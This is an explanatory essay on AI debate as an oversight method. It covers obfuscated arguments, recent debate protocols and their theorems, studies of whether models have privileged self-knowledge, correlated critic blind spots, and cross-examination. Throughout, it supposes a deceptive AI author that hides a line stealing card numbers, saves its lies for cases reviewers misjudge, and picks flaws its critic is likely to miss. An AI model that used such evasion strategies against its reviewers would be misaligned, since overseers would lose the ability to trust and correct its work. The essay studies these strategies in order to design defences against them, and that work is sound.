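Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The critic could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. Failing to find a mistake in the proof that the test works is therefore some evidence that the proof is sound, but failing to find a factor in a range of numbers is hardly evidence that there is none, since nobody would expect to find one even if it existed. A judge could learn to reject arguments like the author's. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about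 false arguments that look like honest ones, and they note that mathematicians have sometimes believed mistaken proofs for years.

### Sixteen errors in a billion blocks

In the debate about counting primes, the critic could trace a false total to a single number because it knew the true count in every half. In an obfuscated version, the critic lacks that knowledge. Suppose the range contains 2⁴⁰ numbers, about a trillion. Both sides know the exact number of primes in the whole range and can count exactly within any block of 1,024 numbers. For ranges between those sizes, they have only a rule of thumb that is right on average.

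The author overstates the number of primes by 16. When the critic asks for the count in each half, the author estimates both counts with the rule of thumb, then adjusts them equally so that they add up to the claimed total. The count for each half is about 8 too high on average, the count for each quarter about 4 too high, and so on. The critic has the same rule of thumb, and the author's figures look equally plausible for both halves, so the critic has to choose a half at random.

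After 30 halvings, the debate reaches one of 2³⁰ blocks, or about a billion. If the rule of thumb is accurate, only about 16 blocks contain a false count. The critic's chance of reaching one is

$$\frac{16}{2^{30}} = \frac{1}{67{,}108{,}864}$$

The first four random choices do little harm, because both sides still contain errors. After that, roughly one error remains in the part being debated, and each choice has an even chance of excluding it. A less accurate rule of thumb would leave more errors for the critic to find. But the author doesn't know which blocks are wrong either, so asking it what it privately knows would reveal nothing useful.

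### The physics debates

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues had been running debates since 2019 on short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and another used any means to defend a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges who didn't know the physics to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

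In the early debates, the dishonest side often won by dodging questions, so the researchers made each side break its answer into separate claims. Each round dealt with one disputed claim from the round before, and the judge only had to decide the last claim. This made dodging harder but didn't help when the honest debater couldn't tell which claim to dispute.

In one debate, Barnes played both sides, so neither side knew anything the other didn't. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe than from another. The honest side had a simpler argument against this, based on the impossibility of perpetual motion. Barnes was fairly sure the Bernoulli argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the faulty step. A judge might have preferred the simpler argument, but the researchers didn't want to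 rely on a judge to weigh two large arguments about a subject the judge doesn't understand.

By 2020, the researchers thought they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. Their examples break a wrong answer into a tree of smaller claims, and they saw no easy way to find the error without examining every claim. Honest arguments for the right answers could also be long and fail because of one mistake, so length alone didn't show which side was dishonest.

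This evidence is informal, since the researchers published examples but no success rates. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the errors, they replied that they hadn't tested this systematically. They also suggested that AI models might be better than people at this strategy, so even a thorough test with people might underestimate the problem.

### What limited debaters can prove

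In theory, two perfect debaters can help a judge decide any problem in PSPACE, and even harder ones if each can question copies of the other. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can essentially establish only what they could verify with that power. If the debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation, debate can decide only problems in MA.

MA is similar to NP, except that the checker may use random numbers and may occasionally be wrong. A problem is in MA if every correct "yes" has a proof that the checker accepts more than two-thirds of the time, and the checker accepts any attempted proof of a false "yes" less than a third of the time. The proof's length must grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

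Someone must be able to write out an MA proof in full, and the original hope was that debate would remove this requirement. But limited debaters don't know the winning moves in a board game with 10⁸⁸ possible lines of play, so the result of one game between them proves very little.

A reader suggested that both debaters write out complete arguments in terms the judge can follow and then quote from each other's. The researchers agreed this works and thought it close to how developers would run debates in practice, but it covers only arguments short enough to write down. They would trust a longer argument if random checking would find a flaw if there were one, or if the conclusion would still be right despite a few flaws. They thought many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind of argument.

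### Knowledge from reasoning and knowledge from data

Barnes and Christiano distinguish between learning something by reasoning step by step and learning it from patterns in data. An accountant who adds up a column of figures can show every sum. An experienced doctor may recognize that a patient is seriously ill from their resemblance to hundreds of earlier patients, but be unable to give an argument that a layperson could check.

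Debate is designed for knowledge that can be justified in explicit steps. But an expert can be justified in being 90% confident of a claim without being able to write down steps that would justify that confidence to anyone else. Even an honest debater may therefore have to invent a long argument for something it knows by intuition, and this argument may look much like an obfuscated one.

This also weakens an obvious remedy, a further debate about whether the author's argument is obfuscated. The critic may correctly suspect that it is, because it has seen many physics problems and this way of breaking one up tends to get messy. But it can't locate the flaw, and it can't easily prove to the judge that the argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano therefore wanted ways besides debate to check what a model has learned from data.

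### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by limiting debate to arguments that a person could check completely, given enough time. In the simplest version, one AI writes out every step of its argument, the critic names one step it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, an honest debater needs computation proportional only to *T* log *T* for an argument of *T* steps, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however large *T* is. For a million steps, *T* log *T* is about 20 million. The critic wins by repeating the work of the AI that wrote the argument until it reaches the error, so a copy of that AI is capable enough. The proof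 assumes that people's judgements of each step are consistent and that both AIs can predict them.

A second theorem deals with human judgements that vary. It uses the form of debate on which Holland and colleagues based their model, in which the author states a probability at every step and the judge checks a disputed probability by sampling. In this theorem, the samples are people's opinions. For example, if the author leaves a study out of a review because of a supposed flaw in its methods, it has to state the probability that a person would agree that the methods are flawed.

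Small errors in such probabilities can add up, so the theorem requires that changing every probability by at most *ε* changes the chance of reaching a given final answer by less than *Kε*, for some constant *K*. The number of human judgements then grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million opinions on the disputed step, although a more careful proof could presumably reduce this number. An honest debater needs computation proportional to *K*²*T* log *T*, regardless of the liar's abilities. The honest side is no longer certain to win, but it wins with probability at least 3/5, which a developer can raise by repeating the debate.

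Both results also cover an author that invents its own solution and argues for it, provided enough human reflection could verify the argument. This saves the judge a great deal of effort, but the critic may still have to go through everything the author wrote. For the four thousand lines of payment code, the author would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do when the full argument is too long to write.

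### Estimating where the flaw might be

A critic that can't locate an error may still be able to say how likely each step is to contain it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, build a game on this idea. The author is the *prover* and the critic is the *estimator*. The game works as follows:

1. The author answers the question, and the critic gives a probability that the true answer is "yes".
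2. The author says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few smaller claims.
3. The critic gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the smaller claims.
4. The author gains if the new probabilities show that the old one was wrong in the direction it predicted, and loses if they point the other way.
5. The author picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
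6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the critic's new probabilities.

Suppose the author breaks a false claim into ten smaller ones, of which exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The critic says just that, so it gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The author picks one and says that 90% is too low. If later rounds settle the matter correctly, the author gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten:

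$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

The author gains nothing on average, and would do no better by claiming that 90% is too high. The author now has to find a mistake in the critic's probabilities, whereas in the older game the critic had to find the flaw. If neither side can find a mistake, the critic wins.

The main theorem has two halves. Let *d* be the number of times the debate moves to a smaller claim, and let *ρ* measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in the smaller claims. If an honest author can answer every smaller claim and its argument is stable enough, it earns at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average, however much computing power the critic has. The other half limits what a dishonest author can earn. For any author, some critic can hold its average reward to

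$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the author is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where *η* is a margin that the critic can shrink by using more computation. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 5, an honest author earns at least 1/4,096. An author that is right about 90% of questions earns at most nine-tenths of that, plus *η*. Training that rewards the author therefore favours being right, as long as *η* is small by comparison.

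The critic needs more computation than the author, by a factor that Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit to something proportional to

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round and *n* is the length of the question. This doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the argument, which is the important improvement. But 2³*<sup>q</sup>* is 64 when *q* is 2, 32,768 when *q* is 5 and about a billion when *q* is 10. A critic with the same skill as the author but no extra computing time may therefore not be enough. These are upper limits, so a practical critic might manage with much less.

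The proof also lets the critic consult the author's strategy at every step of its calculation, much as a copy of the author could ask itself what it would do. The critic could therefore have avoided any error in its probabilities that the author can recognise. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover an author with information that its copy lacks. If only the author knows which of the ten claims is false, it can keep choosing true ones and collect 0.1 each time.

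The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so an author that has learned to play well may still be wrong about a small share of them, and a deceptive author could save its lies for those. The researchers assume that the author settles on a strategy first and the critic then finds its best reply. They recommend giving the critic several rounds of training for each round the author gets, so that it can adapt.

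### Arguments that survive a few errors

An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an *ε* probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* probability of being wrong. This must hold however the errors are correlated. A lower *ρ* means a sturdier argument.

Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a drug, and the author concludes that a majority do. If that conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so a critic that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance of picking a wrong one. *ρ* is the inverse of that minimum chance, 66/17, or about 3.9. The table compares this value with those for other arguments.

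| Why the conclusion is supposed to hold | *ρ* | Chance that one well-chosen random check finds an error, if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|
| All of 99 steps are correct | 99 | at least 1 in 99 |
| 50 of 99 studies support it | 50 | at least 1 in 50 |
| 66 of 99 studies support it | 3.9 | at least 1 in 3.9 |
| Any one of three safeguards is enough, and all three work | 1 | certain |

An earlier version of the prover–estimator paper, from 2025, defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the error. This is a small example of the difficulty the paper is about, since the original authors missed the error despite having every reason to check their proof.

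An honest author loses if it can find only an unstable argument, but such an argument doesn't let a dishonest author win. When an honest author loses this way, the developer can't use its work even if the work is good. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check proofs and using debate for conclusions based on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

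The claim that payment code contains no line that steals card numbers is unfortunately more like a mathematical proof. If the author argues that each of the four thousand lines is harmless, *ρ* is 4,000. The author might instead argue that three separate safeguards would each stop card numbers from leaving the company. That argument is much more stable, but each safeguard may depend on many lines of code. A developer could help by building simple safeguards before asking the author for any code.

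### A critic that picks at random

Four of the same researchers later simplified the game in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The AI author breaks its claim into smaller ones and says whether each is true. If the critic shows that *ρ* is above an agreed limit, the author loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the author breaks that claim up in turn. After *d* levels, a person judges the remaining claim.

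If the author's original answer is false, it loses with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d}}$$

whatever it does and however much computing power it has. An honest author always wins, provided that it can answer every smaller claim and finds an argument within the limit on *ρ*. The critic doesn't need to know which claims are false, or anything else about the subject beyond how the claims fit together. Its work in a single debate doesn't increase with the liar's abilities, so it could even be weaker than the author.

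With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer, so about 4,700 debates are enough to catch it with 99% probability. If each claim has 99 parts, checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take about 9.5 billion checks. But each debate needs a human judgement, and 4,700 judgements is a lot for a single answer. A large penalty, as in Saunders's proposal, could reduce this number, but only if mistaken human judgements almost never make an honest author lose the debate.

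This protocol works for the same kind of stable arguments as prover–estimator debate, but its guarantee is stronger because it holds for every question rather than on average. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, so the critic doesn't need to adapt to a particular author.

It doesn't help the critic in the counting example. A claim that depends on both of its halves has *ρ* = 2, and with 30 levels the guaranteed chance of catching a lie is only 1 in 2³⁰. Li and colleagues prove that if every level of an argument has sensitivity of at least *ρ* and the bottom claims are all different, reliably checking the argument takes a number of human judgements at least proportional to *ρ<sup>d</sup>*. This holds even with an honest critic that helps the judge and can see the whole argument.

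Li and colleagues' proof treats human judgement as a black box that people can consult but not look inside. For some mathematical problems, researchers have found much faster checks by using the exact rules the checker follows. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement. They leave open whether a critic that can solve the same problems as the argument's author could use that ability to do better.

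### From the theorems to trained models

None of the three papers tests its protocol with language models. In the 2023 work, the researchers used a computer to check one of their proofs, but this doesn't show whether models can learn to play the game. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which debate helped some weaker AI judges, including the one by Kenton and colleagues, but describe them only as inspired by the theory. The experiments also predate prover–estimator debate. To test that protocol, its designers suggest asking both models whether each step of an argument seems true and comparing the probabilities they give.

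The theorems show that good strategies exist, but debaters still have to learn them in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn the judge's standards from its verdicts. In one example, the author repeatedly answers the same yes-or-no question and supports its answer each time with one of two arguments. One argument leads the judge to the right answer whatever the critic replies, while the other leads the judge to side with whichever answer the critic supports.

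There is a 1 in 4 chance that the author starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the critic then agrees, the author wins, so it has no reason to change and gives the wrong answer forever. Agreeing is still optimal for a critic whose only goal is to keep its worst-case losses low, because in the worst case the author has an unbeatable argument and the critic loses every round whether or not it objects.

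The solution in this example is to count only the losses the critic could have avoided. The critic then always objects, and the author makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before it finds the right answer. In another example, even debaters scored this way can be wrong half the time, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues take this as a reason to explore cooperative training. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the right answer, and a critic that cooperates with a deceptive author may help it deceive.

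Wrong verdicts can also multiply the debaters' mistakes. Suppose the best cooperating debaters would make at most *d* mistakes while learning from a perfectly reliable judge (this *d* is not the number of levels). If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *k* × *d*. A learner that is told the answer after each attempt can keep its mistakes much closer to *k*, even if some of those answers are wrong. In a debate, the learner sees only who won, so one wrong verdict can mislead it about many later questions. All three protocols depend on human judgement at the last step, and a deceptive author has an incentive to steer the debate towards claims that people tend to misjudge.

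## Whether a copy of the author knows what the author knows

Some of the theorems about debate let the critic consult the author's strategy, much as a copy of the author could ask itself what it would do. *Writeup*, an account of the 2019 physics debates by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, makes the stronger assumption that because the two debaters are copies of each other, "they know everything the other knows". Its scheme for questioning a dishonest debater depends on this, because the honest debater has to know in advance how the other would answer or, if the answers would vary, how likely each one is. The human debaters weren't copies, so they had to tell each other enough, in good faith, to avoid being continually surprised.

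A reader objected that two copies can spend their effort on different things. If each races to solve its own puzzle, neither knows the other's solution, even if both can see both puzzles. Likewise, an author that has spent an hour on the payment code has learned things that its copy hasn't, although the copy could have done the same work.

The reply was that the debaters should share *activations* as well as weights. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular text, whereas weights stay the same from one task to the next. The debaters could be two output parts, or "heads", on one network or, more realistically, a single head that the developer consults twice. The person who replied was unsure about these details, and even less sure whether anything like debate would work.

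### What a critic can share with the author

Equally capable critics can have different amounts of the author's private knowledge. In the table, each row after the first adds something to the row above.

| What the critic shares with the author | Private knowledge this removes | What only the author may still know |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training data | Facts and techniques that both models learned | Anything only its own training taught it, and everything about this job |
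| The same weights | Everything it learned in training, including books it memorised | Its instructions, what it tried and what it chose |
| Its instructions and written reasoning | Stated aims, abandoned drafts and rejected options | Anything it worked out without writing it down |
| Its internal state while writing | In principle, anything it computed | Nothing, though the critic may be unable to put all of it into words |

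Logs can't reveal that the author plagiarised a book it memorised in training, but a copy with the same weights has memorised the same book and may recognise the passage. The copy can't learn from its weights that a user asked the author to hide something, or which of the four thousand lines the author altered last.

A developer can recreate the author's internal state by giving a copy the author's complete transcript and adding a request for criticism at the end. This works because in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the activations at each word depend only on the weights and the text up to that point. The copy's activations over the transcript therefore match the author's, apart from tiny rounding differences. The transcript must be complete, because removing an instruction or a passage of reasoning changes the activations for everything after it. An ordinary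 reviewer reads the finished code under its own instructions, so its activations differ from the author's even if it has the same weights. A copy that continues the author's transcript also inherits whatever led the author to deceive, so it may be more likely to share the author's aims.

Without the transcript, a copy can still try to guess what the author did. Suppose the author has 20 equally good places to hide a harmful line and picks one at random. A copy that guesses the place will be right 5% of the time. If the author's model instead chooses one place 60% of the time, a copy that can predict this can check that place first and find the line there 60% of the time. The copy's advantage over an unrelated critic depends on how well a model can predict its own choices, which researchers have measured on simpler tasks.

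### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, sets out the *privileged access hypothesis*, which holds that a model can, if asked in the right way, use information about itself that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour alone. If that is true, a copy of the author could know things about the author that an equally capable critic from another model family could not learn by studying it.

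*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) developed what has become the standard test. A model must predict, without writing out any reasoning, a property of an answer it has not yet given, such as the second letter of the word it would add to "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would add "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u".

Researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. They then tested how well both models predicted Llama's behaviour on new kinds of prompt. If only the examples mattered, GPT-4o should have done at least as well as Llama. The researchers also swapped the models' roles, in case Llama was simply better at this sort of prediction.

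Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, made the same comparison for what happens inside a model. In one task, they took some of Qwen3-8B's activations for "Rome is the capital of" and inserted them while it processed "Paris is the capital of". The explaining model had to predict whether Qwen's answer would change, and to what. In another, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the explaining model had to predict what Qwen would answer without the hint.

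| Experiment | Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of Llama's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a user's hint or challenge sways Llama | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of inserting other activations into Qwen | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
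| Li and colleagues | Effect of removing a hint from Qwen's question | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |

GPT-4o did not catch up with Llama when given more examples, as its accuracy levelled off at roughly 35% after about 10,000. Binder and colleagues also retrained GPT-4o to answer more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any examples of predictions about its new behaviour. Its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones only 21.7%, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

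These results are less encouraging for a critic of long work. Binder and colleagues' models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character of a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review or the length of a reply. The researchers suspect that a model predicts itself by briefly simulating its next word, which is impossible for a long answer. An author's decision about where to hide a line among four thousand probably depends on much more than its next word. Special training also mattered a great deal, as GPT-4o predicted itself correctly only 32.6% of the time without it. Even then, the training did not clearly improve models' ability to coordinate with themselves.

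*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, reports that models without special training generally predicted their own outputs better than other models did (*p* = 0.021). In one task, which is close to what a critic has to do, a model sees an answer it gave earlier and has to identify which of five wordings of a question produced it. The ten models listed were right 36% to 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A copy may therefore be able to infer something about the author's instructions from the finished work, although inferring a hidden purpose is much harder than choosing among five wordings. The other models in this benchmark had not been trained on the target's behaviour, so the comparison is weaker evidence of privileged access than Binder and colleagues' experiment.

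### Self-knowledge or similarity

A model may predict itself well only because no other model is as similar to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences in training can make one model worse at predicting another, even if neither can introspect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models predicted other models better the more similar they were. Models predicted themselves no better than this similarity would suggest.

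Another result from Li, Guo and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained models to describe what particular patterns in Llama 3.1 8B's activations represent, then scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own activations, and its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations.

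A copy of the author has the advantage whether it comes from introspection or similarity, so the distinction matters little to a developer choosing a critic. But if similarity is enough, a closely related model may do almost as well as an exact copy.

More importantly, several recent tests find little or no advantage of either kind. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. In *The Quine Test* (2026), models wrote descriptions of a model's behaviour from matched information. In one set of experiments, the fidelity of self-descriptions and observers' descriptions did not detectably differ, and both averaged 0.798.

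General ability can also matter more than self-knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama 3 70B's answers were correct better than Llama did, and attributes this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) similarly found that the success of explanations depended at least as much on the explaining model's capability as on whether it was explaining itself.

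Some apparent self-knowledge may be knowledge of language models in general. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models about their temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. They judged their own text no better than another model's, and did not beat chance on either. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), several models predicted their own behaviour on the same tests. The average of the other models' predictions about *themselves* fitted a model's behaviour better than its own prediction did (+0.35 against +0.24). This comparison somewhat favours the other models, because an average is usually less noisy than a single answer. Still, the result is hard to explain if each model has much private insight into itself.

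*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tested whether models could predict the cruxes, meaning the considerations a forecast depends on, that would come up when they or another model made a forecast. Models had an average advantage of only about one percentage point when predicting their own cruxes. Changing which model extracted the cruxes from the finished forecasts made a difference of 6 to 14 points. This suggests that a critic trying to learn why an author reached a conclusion would gain very little from being the same model.

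Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question experiments that seem to show models reading their own internal states. One such experiment gave models false evidence, for instance that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly their activations still favoured Paris. The models then had to classify this strength into one of three levels. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on the network's initial representations of the words "France" and "Rome", and it was right 57% of the time. The classifier learned from more examples than Gemma was given, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of ability, but they show that the answer was available in the prompt, where a critic from any model family could have found it.

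Singh and colleagues also re-examined evidence that models can detect when a researcher alters their activations. Four open models often reported tampering when the researchers had only used a prompt to push them towards a particular idea. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect something unusual without recognizing that its source is internal. A critic that inherited the author's internal state might similarly suspect a problem in the work without being able to identify it.

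The evidence for privileged access is therefore strongest for very short answers and for the immediate effects of a change inside the model, and weak for broader behaviour. Several of the negative results come from models with around 8 billion parameters, and larger models might do better. Binder and colleagues found an advantage of less than one point for GPT-3.5, compared with more than ten for stronger models. These experiments all test what information a model has about its general tendencies. They do not test whether a copy has information about what the author did in a particular session, which the weights could not provide.

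### What the author's written reasoning adds

A critic can learn much more about a particular session if it can read the author's reasoning. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first would judge a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 such pairs of cases and calculated

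$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where *A* is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%, meaning that accuracy has risen by 30% of the largest possible improvement. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions when the predictors read the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

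They also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. If explanations contain private knowledge, the originals should be more useful than the replacements.

| Family of the model that gave the answer | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
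| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The originals were more useful in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged access. Some of the advantage may come from the models having seen their own reasoning traces, but the Gemma models, which don't produce such traces, had an advantage too.

However, explanations by outsiders provided about nine-tenths of the gain in each family. Most of what a reader learned was what another competent model would have said to support the same answer. This helps a critic understand honest work, but to catch a deception, the critic needs information that only the author has, such as why it added an unnecessary connection to an outside server.

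Some explanations made prediction worse. For about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, killing four men, and making it swerve, killing four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reviewer who read only the explanation would have expected it to let the car continue again.

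The models in this study had no clear reason to misreport their reasoning, and Mayne and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how the results relate to a malicious author. The task was also to predict answers rather than to find flaws. A critic should therefore use the author's reasoning to decide where to look, then check what it finds against the code and the log of the author's actions. For instance, if the author claims in its reasoning that a connection is for error reports, the critic can check what data the code sends through it.

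### Shared blind spots

Everything that makes a copy knowledgeable about the author also makes it likely to repeat the author's mistakes, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that models gain least from checking their own answers. A critic from another model family can still share some of the author's errors. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) had models propose changes to small machine-learning systems and predict the results. Every model tested underestimated the size of large changes. A critic from any of these families might therefore miss the error in a research plan that relied on such an estimate.

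The same experiment found no favouritism. A model's predictions about its own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models' predictions, after allowing for how optimistic each model was overall. So a copy of the author can still miss what the author missed, even if it judges the author's work impartially.

The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose two critics each miss a fraction *m* of all flaws, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a given flaw is

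$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

If two critics each miss 20% of flaws, they both miss 4% of flaws when their errors are independent (correlation *r* = 0), 12% when *r* = 0.5, and 20% when they always miss the same flaws (*r* = 1). In the last case, the second review catches nothing that the first missed. Two copies with the same instructions and information are probably much closer to that case than two models from different families.

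A developer therefore faces a trade-off between shared knowledge and shared blind spots. The last column of the invented example below assumes that the two critics' misses are independent.

| Kind of flaw | Copy of the author catches | Different model catches | At least one of them catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on specialised knowledge the author's model has | 90% | 30% | 93% |
| Is of a kind the author's model tends to overlook | 40% | 80% | 88% |

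If flaws occurred by chance, the copy would be the better single critic whenever more than 40% of them were of the first kind. But a deceptive author that knows which single critic will review its work can choose the kind of flaw that critic is more likely to miss. It can escape a copy 60% of the time with the second kind, and a different model 70% of the time with the first. If both critics review the work, its best chance of escaping is 12%.

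The real figure would be higher if the two families share some errors, as they did in the machine-learning predictions. The developer could make the reviews less alike by giving the author's full transcript to the copy and only the finished code to the other model. The copy could then look for anything suspicious in how the author made its decisions, while the other model reviewed the code without having read the author's reasons.

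## Whether questioning the author exposes the deception

A critic can ask the author about things only the author knows. But a deceptive author can lie, and if it hears the questions one after another, it can adapt each lie to what the critic has just learned. Barnes and colleagues encountered this problem in their physics debates and addressed it with *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions separate copies of its opponent that cannot compare answers.

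### Claims that change their meaning

Each argument in the physics debates could be at most 250 characters long, which is too short to define every term. Dishonest debaters exploited the resulting vagueness by claiming that *X* is true and that *X* implies *Y*, using a phrase for *X* that had two meanings. One meaning made the first claim true and the other made the second claim true, but neither made both true. The debater switched between the meanings depending on which claim they were defending.

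For example, there are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but an author claims there are five, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the critic disputes the second count, the author replies that the range includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If the critic objects that the author has counted 5 twice, the author replies that the range starts above 5.

The critic could ask for a definition, but in the physics debates a definition usually contained more terms that needed defining. The judge couldn't rule against every vague argument, because the honest side had the same 250-character limit and could be vague too.

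### Questioning a copy from earlier in the debate

Cross-examination works as follows:

1. The author makes an argument, and the developer keeps a copy of the author as it was at that moment.
2. The critic puts a short question about the argument to this copy, which knows nothing of the later debate.
3. The critic may ask the question about ten times, each time to a fresh copy, and choose which answer to show the judge.
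4. If the copies agree, the critic attacks whichever step their answer makes false.
5. If they disagree, or if the author later contradicts them, the critic shows the judge the inconsistency.

In the example, the dishonest debater's copy answers that "between 5 and 10" means above 5 and up to 10. The critic then disputes the second count, because 7 is the only prime in that range.

Developers can easily question a language model without its memory of the earlier conversation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer can run several copies of the model or remove the earlier messages before asking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly describes erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's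 time.

Barnes and colleagues work through a harder case, about an iceberg with a large air bubble floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. In fact, the iceberg weighs almost the same as before, so it takes up the same total space below the waterline. More of that space is now ice and less is air. The critic asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the underwater volume of the ice and air together or of the ice alone. There are three possible outcomes:

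- **The copies usually answer "the ice alone".** This displacement does increase, but water spills only if the total increases. The critic attacks the step from displacement to spilling.
- **The copies usually answer "the ice and air".** The critic attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.
- **The copies refuse to choose.** The critic rewords the question to meet their objections. If they still refuse, it shows the judge that the author is being evasive.

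Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they give no success rates.

### Why it lets debate settle harder problems

In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to *NEXP* (nondeterministic exponential time), which includes problems where a correct "yes" has a proof far too long to write down. For example, a short rule could specify which countries are neighbours on a map of 2²⁰⁰ countries. If three colours are enough to give neighbours different colours, the proof is a list of 2²⁰⁰ colours, one for each country.

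Without cross-examination, an author that falsely claims to have such a list can make up each colour when the critic asks for it. It looks back at its earlier answers and picks a colour that doesn't clash, and the debate may well end before the author runs out of choices.

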